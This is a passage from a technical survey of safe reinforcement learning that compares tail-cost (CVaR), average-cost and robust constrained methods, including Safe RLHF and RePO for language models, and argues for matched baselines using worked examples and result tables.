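Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard average-cost algorithms on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the point robot drives to goals among hazards. CPO had the lowest mean cost, 19, but its worst 10 per cent of episodes averaged 139. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher mean cost, 47, but its worst 10 per cent averaged 110. CPO was therefore safer on average but less safe in the worst episodes, where both methods' average costs exceeded the limit of 25.

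They also built a method of their own, OQ-SAC. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a learner that reuses stored experience, with a penalty on the predicted tail cost of each action and a tendency to explore actions that look promising. On a box-pushing task its mean cost was 20 and its tail was 204. The worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so practically all the cost fell in those episodes, as it does for policy B. (The robot also earned almost no reward.)

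On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with a speed limit, OQ-SAC had a tail cost of 0, while SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost, had one of 597. The tail penalty alone doesn't explain this difference. Tetteh and Fleming also ran OQ-SAC with a penalty on mean cost instead of CVaR, and this version kept its tail within the limit on all three training runs too. The same happened on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the mean-cost version earned more reward than the full method. Without the mean-cost version, a reader would probably have credited CVaR for the advantage over SAC-Lagrangian. Lagrangian methods with a lower internal limit on average cost also reached safe tails, though with one run each. One possible explanation for OQ-SAC's advantage is the penalty weight, which all its versions hold at a value chosen for each task.

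Stricter constraints did not bring the tail cost within the limit of 25 in the hazard task. Tetteh and Fleming plotted 17 policies, most of them from four families of stronger or tail-aware constraints, and none met the limit. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. If a new method misses the limit on this task, its result is therefore the same as that of everything else they tried.

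### Four meanings of "risk-averse"

The term "risk-averse" covers methods with different goals, including those that constrain the CVaR of cost. Policies A and B show this if A always earns a reward of 80 and B always earns 100, even in its costly episodes.

A method that constrains the tail of the *cost*, with a tail fraction of 0.1 and a limit of 25, selects A. A method that maximises the tail of the *return*, the average reward over the worst share of episodes, selects B, because B's worst return is 100. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective of the second kind, the average reward over a model's worst responses. This objective has no separate cost, so it protects against harm only as far as harm lowers the reward.

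A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the return's variance from the mean return. B also scores higher under this objective, since its return never varies. Unlike a tail objective, a variance penalty penalizes unusually high returns as well as low ones. A policy that returns 100 or 300 with equal chance does better in every episode than one that always returns 90, yet it scores lower if the penalty is large enough.

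The remaining difference is whether a method applies the risk measure once, to the episode's total cost, or re-applies it at each step. If an episode has two steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a cost of 100, the total is 200 in 1 per cent of episodes and 100 in 18 per cent, so the worst 10 per cent average 110. Methods that re-apply the measure start from the last step, where the worst tenth of outcomes average 100. They add this 100 to the first step's cost as if it were certain and average the worst tenth again, which gives 200. The policy meets a limit of 150 under the first calculation but not the second.

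None of these methods is a direct alternative to another. A return-tail method that earns more in its worst episodes than PPO-Lagrangian has beaten an algorithm that was not designed to raise returns in those episodes. Comparing algorithms requires the same risk measure, applied to the same quantity, at the same risk level and over the same period.

A table that reports only mean return puts risk-averse methods at a disadvantage. Plain PPO maximises only mean return, so a perfect risk-averse method can at best match a perfect PPO, and it will usually score lower. The benefit of risk aversion is visible only if the table also reports the tail cost, tail return or variance for every method, including PPO.

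### What plain PPO can isolate

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with this baseline. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that generalise the second formula for CVaR by allowing other functions in place of $\max(\cdot,0)/\alpha$. The experiments use CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.3.

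Lee and colleagues constrain the cost of single steps, not of whole episodes. Across all the steps a policy takes, with later ones discounted, the average cost of the worst 30 per cent must not exceed a limit. In one set of tasks the cost is the robot's speed, and the limit is half the top speed that a PPO agent reached. In the other set the cost is 1 when the robot breaks a navigation rule and 0 otherwise, and the limit is zero. The simulator is deterministic apart from the agent's own choices, which would leave little risk to manage, so they added noise to every action in both training and testing. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and actions range from −1 to 1.

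The navigation results are averages over ten episodes:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

PPO never receives the cost, so the gap measures the combined effect of adding a constraint and the method used to enforce it. It can't show that a tail constraint did better than a constraint on the average would have. The tail fraction could not have mattered in these tasks. If a share $p$ of steps breaks the rule, the CVaR of a 0-or-1 quantity is $p/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, so it is zero only when the average cost is zero. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero would have been a matched baseline.

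The same formula shows that a per-step tail is a poor measure of bad episodes. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, policy A is unsafe on 2 per cent of its steps and policy B on 1.5 per cent. B therefore looks safer than A at every tail fraction above 0.015, and the two tie at smaller ones, even though one in ten of B's episodes costs 150. A per-step method and a method for the CVaR of episode cost can favour different policies here even if both work perfectly.

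Lee and colleagues add that no other PPO-based constrained method in the published Safety-Gymnasium results reached zero violations. Training towards a limit such as 25 does not push violations down to zero. Lee and colleagues also restarted every episode from the same state, which makes a task easier than the usual shuffled layouts do. In the Push task, their constrained agent earned more reward than PPO, which they interpret as the constraint guiding the agent towards better behaviour. That may be right, but a constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the result also means PPO had not found a good policy there.

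The speed tasks are a better place to look for an effect of the tail, because speed varies continuously. The algorithm adjusts a variable to track the edge of the tail, and over 100 episodes after training this variable matched the edge in the measured speeds, so the optimiser works as designed. This doesn't show whether its agents are safer than agents with a limit on average speed. Testing that would take one more run of the same code with the tail fraction set to 1, which Lee and colleagues note makes the constraint risk-neutral. The violation counts would need careful interpretation, because an agent can meet the tail constraint and still exceed the speed limit. If the fastest 30 per cent of steps average exactly the limit and half of them exceed it, Safety-Gymnasium would count about 150 violations in 1,000 steps.

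### A tail constraint on a mobile robot

He and colleagues directly compared methods with different constraints. They trained a wheeled robot to cross a simulated 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. Their method, VIA, limits the mean cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes to 10. The baselines all use either TD3, a learner that reuses stored experience as SAC does, or its extension TD7. RCPO subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, WCSAC estimates the tail by assuming that costs follow a bell curve, and CVaR-CPO learns the quantiles of the cost.

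| Method | Constraint | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7 | 15.0 | not reported |
| TD7 | None | 78.0 | 12.0 | not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0 | 36.0 | 3.52 |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0 | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | Tail of cost | 88.0 | 12.0 | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | Tail of cost | 76.0 | 24.0 | 3.22 |
| VIA | Tail of cost | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.52 |

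He and colleagues conclude that the constraint formulation significantly affects performance. The table supports this only weakly, because methods with the same constraint differ so much. The two average-cost methods are 26 points apart in success, and the three tail methods span 22 points. RCPO limits only average cost, yet it collided less often than two of the three tail methods.

Comparing individual pairs is more informative. Comparing TD3 with VIA shows the combined effect of the constraint and everything built around it, as the comparison with PPO did for Lee and colleagues. CVaR-CPO has the same kind of constraint as VIA, so comparing those two tests the algorithm. But CVaR-CPO normally learns only from fresh data, and He and colleagues moved it to a learner that reuses old data. They argue that a cost estimate like the one CVaR-CPO relies on becomes less reliable when old data is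 reused, so the move may explain part of VIA's lead.

The best test of the constraint compares VIA at three tail fractions. At 0.9, which is close to a limit on average cost, VIA succeeded in 86.0 per cent of runs and collided in 12.0 per cent. At 0.5 the figures were 90.0 and 10.0 per cent, and at 0.1 they were 98.3 and 1.7 per cent. Only the tail fraction changed, so this is evidence that focusing on the worst episodes helped, although it rests on five training runs and ten start-and-goal pairs. A run at 0.9 with a lower cost limit would show whether a stricter limit alone has the same effect.

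It is unclear whether VIA met its own constraint, because He and colleagues report its mean cost, 1.52, but not its CVaR, which could be as high as 15.2 with that mean. Their training rule can also miss a violation. It raises the penalty on cost when the sum of the 90 per cent quantile and the mean cost exceeds 10. If a policy has a cost of 100 in 9 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, its quantile is 0 and its mean is 9, so the penalty falls even though the CVaR is 90. A low cost also does not imply few collisions. A crash adds no more cost than one step near an obstacle and then ends the episode, so a robot that drives straight into a cylinder may finish well under the limit.

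Another measure tests whether a policy stays safe when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. A verification tool bounds the actions the policy could then choose, and a simulation checks whether any of nine actions within those bounds would cause a collision over the next control interval. VIA passed in 99.1 per cent of states and RCPO in 97.4 per cent, although RCPO had the lower mean cost. This supports the claim that average cost misses some risks. But the measure concerns sensor error, not the cost tail that VIA constrains, and unconstrained TD3 passed in 98.4 per cent of states, more than any constrained baseline.

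### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Developers of language models have adopted the CMDP as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model to score well on it. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of harmfulness and trains a cost model on them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, a cost $C(x,y)$ of zero or less means that the answer is safe. PPO-Lagrangian then maximises reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, subject to

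$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[C(x,y)\bigr]\le 0 .$$

The constraint averages cost over prompts and answers together. Unlike in the robot tasks, a limit of zero does not make average and worst-case constraints equivalent, because a very safe answer has a negative cost that can offset the positive cost of an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets the limit, but the second answer is still unsafe.

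Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) requires a cost of at most zero for every prompt and answer. It replaces the cost with $\max(C,0)$, so that safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones, and pushes the average of this clipped cost towards zero. In each training batch, it scores safe answers only on helpfulness and gives unsafe ones an added penalty that grows as long as violations continue.

The baselines are Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains directly on preference pairs, first for one goal and then for the other, with a fixed weight between them. Peng and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They measured helpfulness as the change in reward from the starting model, and safety as the mean cost and the share of answers with a cost of at most zero. They also had GPT-4o judge the safety of answers to a partly different set of prompts.

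| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe answers, cost model (%) | Safe answers, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | – | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72 | 59.50 |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, start | – | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
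| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73 | 24.95 |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

Safe RLHF kept its average cost well below the limit on both models, yet the same cost model rated 9 per cent of its answers on Alpaca-7B and 23 per cent on Llama as unsafe. In practice, then, a model can meet the average constraint and still break a constraint on how often its answers are unsafe. SACPO's result on Llama is not evidence either way, because its mean cost of 4.12 breaks the average constraint too.

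Peng and colleagues say that the comparison with Safe RLHF doubles as an ablation of the clipping, since clipping is the main difference between the algorithms. But something else seems to differ too, because RePO's models also satisfy Safe RLHF's constraint and are more helpful than Safe RLHF's own models. Apart from the drift penalty, they are better solutions to Safe RLHF's problem, so a looser constraint can't explain the improvement. Differences in training might explain it. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues trained RePO themselves but used models already released by their developers for both baselines. For Llama, they trained all three, but RePO's learning rate for the language model was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's.

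Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the constraint. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and trained from there with both methods. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further, as expected when its constraint already holds, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. Across this and two other sets of prompts, with five runs each, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF's training, compared with a few per batch for RePO.

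A fully matched baseline would be easy to build by running Safe RLHF's PPO-Lagrangian on the clipped cost, with a limit of zero and RePO's training settings. It would have the same constraint as RePO, and its multiplier would follow the same update as RePO's penalty, apart from a cap. Any remaining difference between the two would come from how RePO treats safe and unsafe answers within a batch. Comparing this baseline with ordinary Safe RLHF under the same settings would measure the effect of the constraint.

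Two later proposals change Safe RLHF's constraint in other ways, but only one addresses the problem that safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on average harm and adds a guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet it. A model could meet that limit with near certainty and still have this problem. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole cost distributions and aims for a cost that is stochastically smaller than the reference model's, meaning no higher at any quantile. This covers the tail, but the standard is relative, so it is easier to meet if the reference model gives many harmful answers.

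## Robust methods against methods trained for one environment

A limit on tail cost protects against unlucky episodes, but the agent learns from a single environment, usually a simulator, how often those episodes occur. The real environment may differ, for example because the floor is more slippery or the robot's joints have worn out. Robust methods train a policy to stay within the cost limit in every environment in an uncertainty set, whereas CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and most of the tail methods assume one nominal environment.

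Write $J_r(\pi,p)$ and $J_c(\pi,p)$ for the expected reward and cost of a policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $p$. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, define the robust CMDP as

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,p)\le d,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set. The environment with the lowest reward and the one with the highest cost may be different members of the set.

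If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the nominal environment, the robust problem is an ordinary CMDP. Adding environments can only make the constraint stricter, so any policy that satisfies the robust constraint also satisfies the nominal one. The robust constraint can therefore explain a lower reward in a nominal test, but not a violation.

### A shortcut across a slippery floor

Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 25 can take two routes to its goal. The shortcut earns a reward of 100, but incurs a cost of 200 if the robot slips. The detour earns 85 and incurs no cost. In the nominal environment, the robot slips on the shortcut with probability 0.05, so the shortcut's expected cost is 10.

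| Slip chance in the test | Expected cost of the shortcut | Better feasible route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | Shortcut |
| 0.10 | 20 | Shortcut |
| 0.125 | 25 | Shortcut |
| 0.15 | 30 | Detour |

A non-robust method trained at a slip chance of 0.05 takes the shortcut, while a robust method whose uncertainty set covers every slip chance from 0.05 to 0.15 takes the detour. The non-robust method earns 15 more units of reward when tested at 0.05, but the robust method wins at 0.15 because the shortcut exceeds the cost limit. The ranking reverses at 0.125, where the shortcut's cost reaches the limit of 25. Each method solves its own problem optimally, so the choice of test environment decides the winner unless the author reports every method on every test.

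Averaging over environments can hide the difference. If a test draws slip chances evenly from 0.05 to 0.15, the shortcut's mean cost is 20, which is within the limit, but the shortcut exceeds the limit in a quarter of those environments.

The example assumes that the robot always takes the same route. If it may choose at random, the best robust policy takes the shortcut in five episodes out of six. That policy earns 97.5 and has a cost of exactly 25 at a slip chance of 0.15. The ranking still reverses at a slip chance of 0.125.

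A lower cost limit can sometimes replace robust training. Tripling the slip chance triples the shortcut's cost, so a nominal limit of 25/3, about 8.3, also excludes the shortcut. This works only because all the cost comes from slipping. If a third route earned 95 and cost 12 regardless of the slip chance, the robust method would choose it, but the lower nominal limit would rule it out. Comparing a robust method with a non-robust baseline that has a lower limit therefore helps show whether the robust method has learned which costs grow when the environment changes or has only become more cautious.

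### Why two robust methods may solve different problems

Many uncertainty sets contain all transition probabilities within a certain distance, the radius, of the nominal ones. If $p_i$ is the nominal probability of outcome $i$ and $q_i$ the altered one, common distances include

- the L1 distance, $\sum_i |q_i-p_i|$
- total variation, which is half the L1 distance
- chi-squared, $\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$
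- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i\ln(q_i/p_i)$.

A radius of 0.1 means something different under each of them:

| Distance, with a radius of 0.1 | Highest slip chance in the set | Worst expected cost of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Chi-squared | 0.119 | 23.8 |
| Total variation | 0.15 | 30 |
| KL | 0.173 | 34.6 |

The shortcut is feasible under the first two sets and infeasible under the others. Adjusting the radii can make the four sets agree in this example, because it has only two outcomes, but in general their shapes still differ. If the robot never slips in the nominal simulator, a total variation set with a radius of 0.1 includes a slip chance of 0.1, while the KL and chi-squared sets include none, because they can't give any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model.

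The radius also depends on what the set is for. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses L1 sets to cover errors in a model estimated from data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ observations of a state and action, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^{S}SA}{\delta}},$$

which gives a set that contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.52 after 100 observations of each pair and 0.05 after 10,000. More data therefore makes the method less cautious. That suits estimation error but gives little protection if the floor later becomes wet.

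Robust methods also differ in which quantities they evaluate in the worst case. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) defines one objective that uses the worst case for both reward and cost, and another that uses it only for cost. The second suits tasks in which a changed environment affects safety much more than reward.

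Bossens describes an earlier algorithm that finds a single worst environment, for either reward or cost, and evaluates both quantities in it. Choosing reward rather than cost can reverse the result. Suppose a slip also carries the robot towards the goal and adds 10 to its reward. The shortcut's reward is then lowest when the slip chance is lowest, so an algorithm that searches for the worst reward evaluates the cost at a slip chance of 0.05 and accepts the shortcut. An algorithm that searches for the worst cost rejects it. Bossens instead searches for the environment that minimises the Lagrangian objective, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. In this example, that environment has a slip chance of 0.15 when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.05.

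Most of these methods allow the worst case to differ at every state and action, a property called rectangularity. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without rectangularity, finding a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known. But rectangularity also makes the methods more cautious. If the uncertain quantity is the mass of a pole, the worst case may combine a heavy pole at one step with a light one at the next, although a real pole's mass doesn't change this way and a test usually keeps it fixed for a whole episode.

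### Noisy actions and wrong observations

These sets describe uncertain dynamics, meaning uncertainty about where an action leads. Random noise in a robot's motors fits the same framework, because it changes the probabilities of the next state for each intended action. (If the cost depends on the action itself, the noise changes the cost too.)

Methods designed for uncertain dynamics do not address observation errors, so if one fails under sensor noise, it has failed at a problem it was not designed to solve. With observation errors, the environment behaves as before, but the policy chooses an action for the wrong state. If a sensor error makes the two routes look alike, a robot that has learned to take the detour may still end up on the shortcut, and no set of slip probabilities describes this. Attacks on observations are even harder to handle, because the adversary picks the error that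 most harms the particular policy.

### When a tail constraint matches a robust one

A CVaR constraint, which limits the mean cost of the worst share of episodes, can be equivalent to a robust constraint. If episode outcome $i$ has nominal probability $p_i$ and cost $C_i$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_q\Bigl\{\sum_i q_iC_i\;:\;0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i=1\Bigr\}.$$

The CVaR is the worst expected cost when each outcome's probability may grow by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/3$, the slip chance may rise from 0.05 to 0.15, which gives the shortcut a CVaR of 30. Averaging over the worst third of nominal episodes gives the same number, since that third contains every slip. The shortcut becomes feasible at $\alpha=0.4$, where the slip chance may rise only to the turning point of 0.125.

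In this one-decision problem, a CVaR method with a tail fraction of 1/3 and a robust method with slip chances of up to 0.15 have the same feasible policies, so comparing them tests the algorithms. But this match depends on the robust method's uncertainty set, because CVaR only rescales the probabilities of outcomes that can already happen in the nominal environment.

The equivalence does not carry over directly to problems with many steps and separate uncertainty at each state. Suppose a robot falls off a ledge only if it slips at two steps in a row, each slip has a nominal probability of 0.05, and a fall has a cost of 2,000. The probability of a fall is 0.0025, so the expected cost is 5. CVaR with $\alpha=1/3$, applied to the whole episode, can at most triple the probability of a fall, which raises the cost to 15. A robust method that may triple the slip probability at each step multiplies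 the probability of a fall by nine, which raises the cost to 45. With a cost limit of 25, the policy passes the CVaR test but fails the robust one. Over $n$ steps, the probability of a particular episode can grow by a factor of up to $(1/\alpha)^n$, so a robust method that uses this uncertainty set at every step may be far more cautious than a CVaR method with the same $\alpha$.

### Risk aversion about the environment

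*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) establishes an equivalence that does hold over many steps, because it applies a risk measure at every transition. Its method, RAMU, starts from a probability distribution over possible transition models. For each model, RAMU averages over the next state as usual. It then applies the risk measure across the models, giving more weight to those that lead to low reward or high cost.

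"Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning" proves that applying a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), over a distribution of models is equivalent to optimising reward and limiting cost under the worst reweighting of that distribution. The risk measure determines which reweightings count. In practice, this means the algorithm never has to search for a worst case.

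In the experiments, RAMU collects data only from the nominal simulator. For each stored step, it generates five alternative next states by stretching or shrinking the change in each state variable by up to 20 per cent. It estimates the future reward and cost from each and takes a weighted average. Queeney and Benosman chose the Wang transform as the risk measure, which gives the worst of the five 46 per cent of the weight and the best 6 per cent.

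The experiments used five simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 100 per episode and varied the length of a pole, the length of a walking robot's torso or the density of a four-legged robot's torso. The theorem covers only reweightings of the invented transitions, so it does not guarantee safety under these changes. All six methods used the same underlying safe learner, and each was trained five times per task. Reward and cost in the table are relative to the standard method.

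| Method | Policies within the limit (%) | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, nominal environment only | 51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80 | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Varied environments, same property as in the test | 76 | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Varied environments, different property | 55 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82 | 1.05 | 0.48 |

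The plain-average version is the most informative baseline here. It trains on the same invented transitions as the full method but gives each of the five equal weight. It accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points that RAMU gains over the standard method, so most of the improvement came from training on varied transitions and only six points from risk aversion. The effect of risk aversion also varied by task, adding 16 points when the walking robot walked and subtracting 3 when it ran.

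The standard method's result can't separate these effects, because the method never encountered a changed environment in training. RAMU also had about half the standard method's cost. Running the standard method with a cost limit of 50 would show how much of RAMU's safety a stricter limit could provide by itself.

The adversary, which replaced 5 per cent of the agent's actions during training with actions chosen to raise cost, did slightly better than RAMU on safety overall. It did so only because all its policies stayed within the limit on the four-legged robot; RAMU was safer on the other three tasks. Queeney and Benosman object that such interventions would be dangerous on a real machine, but this concerns which training methods are acceptable, not which final policy is safer.

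### Exposure to changed environments in three other studies

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether constrained agents still meet their constraints in an environment that differs from the one they trained in. They chose six simulated tasks and changed one physical property in each, such as the mass of a pole or the length of a leg. All agents acted only in the nominal environment. At every step, the simulator also computed where the same action would have led under other values of the property. Each uncertainty set contained three values of the property, including the nominal one.

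The robust agents learned from the worst of the three results, while the non-robust agents learned only from the nominal one. The table shows averages over all test environments for agents built on D4PG, a learner that reuses stored experience. Excess cost is how far the average cost exceeded the limit.

| Quantity taken at its worst | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 |
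| Reward | 708 | 0.17 |
| Cost | 684 | 0.11 |
| Reward and cost | 734 | 0.10 |

This design shows that the cost has to be robust. Learning from the worst cost reduced the excess cost by more than a third, while learning from the worst reward barely changed it. The pattern was the same with a second learner, DMPO.

But the agents in the third row differ from those in the first in two ways. Their cost estimates include changed environments, and they use the worst value instead of the average. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a milder variant that averages reward over the set but still uses the worst-case cost. An agent that averaged both reward and cost over the three environments would show whether using the worst case matters or whether exposure to changed environments is enough, as the plain-average version did for RAMU.

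The robust agents were not safe in absolute terms. Their average excess of 0.10 is large, because five of the six tasks have a limit of 0.1 or 0.115. The choice of test values may be one reason, since 39 of the 55 values across the six tasks lie outside their task's training range. For example, the walking robot was trained with torso lengths from 0.30 to 0.34 and tested with lengths from 0.42 to 0.57. Even a perfect solution to the robust problem comes with no guarantee at those lengths, so the violations are weak evidence against the robust algorithms.

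Wan and colleagues took more care to match the constraints. They added their robust training to three existing algorithms and compared each with its original version. The three are PPO-Lagrangian, another average-cost method called CUP, and CPPO, which constrains CVaR. These are the results when a simulated drone follows a path and its mass and inertia change:

| Algorithm | Reward, original | Reward, with Fuz-RL | Violation rate, original | Violation rate, with Fuz-RL |
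|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 203 | 194 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| CUP | 152 | 168 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| CPPO | 124 | 151 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Comparing each robust method with its own original version matters a great deal. The original and robust versions of CUP both had a violation rate of 0.12, while the original PPO-Lagrangian had a rate of 0.58. If Wan and colleagues had compared only the robust CUP with the original PPO-Lagrangian, robust training would have seemed to cause the difference. Over four tasks and three kinds of disturbance, robust training lowered the violation rate in 29 of 36 pairs, left it unchanged in five and raised it in two.

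However, the pairs do not isolate the effect of the robust mechanism. Fuz-RL adds noise of several strengths to states, estimates future reward and cost from the noisy states, and trains a small network to weight the estimates. Wan and colleagues describe separate disturbances of observations, actions and dynamics as test settings, and mention training with disturbances only when all three are combined. So the original algorithms in the separate tests seem to have trained without any disturbance.

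An experiment with a single noise level is close to a baseline with equal exposure, and it produced high violation rates. But it also lacks the stronger noise, so two things changed at once. Training with equal, fixed weights on all the noise levels would be a cleaner test.

Such a test would be valuable because the weighting may have less effect than the theory assumes. Fuz-RL is supposed to be pessimistic by letting the weight of a group of noise levels exceed the sum of its members' weights. But Wan and colleagues describe a network in which a softmax function makes the individual weights add up to 1. Under their formula, a group's weight then equals the sum of its members' weights, and the method reduces to an ordinary weighted average. Their proof mentions a sigmoid function instead, which would not force the weights to add up to 1, so whether the method reduces to an average depends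 on which function the code uses.

Wan and colleagues also ran RAMU, and its results against Fuz-RL differed by type of disturbance. When the dynamics changed, which is the problem RAMU addresses, the Fuz-RL versions had a lower violation rate than RAMU in 4 of 12 comparisons, with one tie. When actions were disturbed, they had a lower rate in 7 of 12, with two ties. They earned more reward than RAMU in most comparisons of both kinds. An overall score across all disturbances would mix RAMU's results on the problem it addresses with its results on others.

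Anyone rerunning these baselines would first have to determine how large the noise should be. The main text gives a scale from −1 to 1 for observation noise, but the appendix gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1.

RP-CRL, the method proposed by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, differs from its first baseline in even more ways. RP-CRL limits the highest cost at any step of an episode and trains under randomly varying gravity. The baseline is a Lagrangian method that limits cumulative cost and trains under normal gravity. Because the constraint, the optimiser and the training environments all differ, readers can't attribute an advantage to any one of them from this comparison.

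The RP-CRL experiments on a cart-pole balancing task included a closer baseline that used RP-CRL's objective but trained under normal gravity. Gravity varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 in RP-CRL's training and 2 in testing. RP-CRL had a peak cost of zero, and the closer baseline also stayed within the cost limit, but the Lagrangian baseline exceeded it. Training under varied gravity therefore increased the safety margin but was not necessary to meet the constraint.

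The comparison on a simulated running robot also included RCRL, an existing method that limits peak cost as RP-CRL does, but trained under normal gravity. Gravity varied less in the test than in RP-CRL's training, with a standard deviation of 1.5 against 2. RP-CRL had therefore already trained under most of the test conditions, while none of the baselines had encountered changed gravity. RCRL may also be at a disadvantage because it is a Lagrangian method. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show with a two-state example that such methods can miss the best policy under a peak-cost constraint. The comparison lacks a natural baseline, RCRL trained under the same varied gravity as RP-CRL.

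### Training every method on the same environments

The simplest way to equalise exposure is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws a new environment for each episode and the agent learns to do well on average. Any non-robust algorithm can train this way without modification. For a matched baseline, the simulator should draw environments from the robust method's uncertainty set, and both methods should train for the same number of steps.

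The choice of range matters as much as varying the properties at all. In Queeney and Benosman's table, varying the property that changes in the test during training raised the share of safe policies from 51 to 76 per cent, while varying another property raised it only to 55. The successful version trained on the middle half of the test range, so its training used information about the test that RAMU's did not. It also needed a simulator with adjustable properties. A poorly chosen range for this baseline will make the robust method look better than it is.

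Domain randomisation exposes the baseline to the same range of environments as the robust method, but its constraint still applies to the average environment. With slip chances drawn evenly from 0.05 to 0.15, the agent takes the shortcut because the mean cost of 20 meets the limit. If it does worse than a robust method at a slip chance of 0.15, the gap measures the effect of guarding against the worst environment instead of the average one, which is usually the effect of interest in a paper on robustness.

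To compare algorithms, the author has to train the baseline under the worst-case constraint as well. When the set is a short list of simulators, as in the study by Mankowitz and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian can approximate this constraint. The highest expected cost over the list is at most 25 exactly when the expected cost in each simulator is at most 25. A CMDP allows several constraints, so the author can label each episode with its simulator and keep a separate multiplier for each simulator. In the slip example, with simulators at 0.05 and 0.15, the multiplier for the 0.15 simulator would rise until the policy no longer took the shortcut every time.

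This baseline keeps one environment for a whole episode, while a rectangular method may assume a different one at each step, so the baseline's constraint can be looser than the robust method's. The baseline matches a test that holds the environment fixed. If both methods stay within the limit in every environment of such a test but the robust method earns less reward, it may be giving up reward to guard against combinations of environments that never occur in the test.

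## What each method knows, and when it must be safe

Besides experience of changed environments, a new method may have other information that its baseline lacks. Its designer may supply a model of the robot's dynamics, a description of the unsafe states, a controller that can rescue the robot, a policy from earlier training, or recorded data. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian normally start with random weights and none of these, and learn about danger only from the cost signal.

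Suppose two robots run the same learning algorithm, and each leaves its safe region 1,000 times during training. The first has no backup controller and falls all 1,000 times. The second has one that rescues it in 97 per cent of cases, so it falls 30 times, although it doesn't learn any better than the first.

| Information | What it makes possible | How to give it to a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Checking an action before taking it | Put the same safety filter around the baseline's policy |
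| Set of unsafe states | Recognising danger before any failure | Compute the baseline's cost from the same set |
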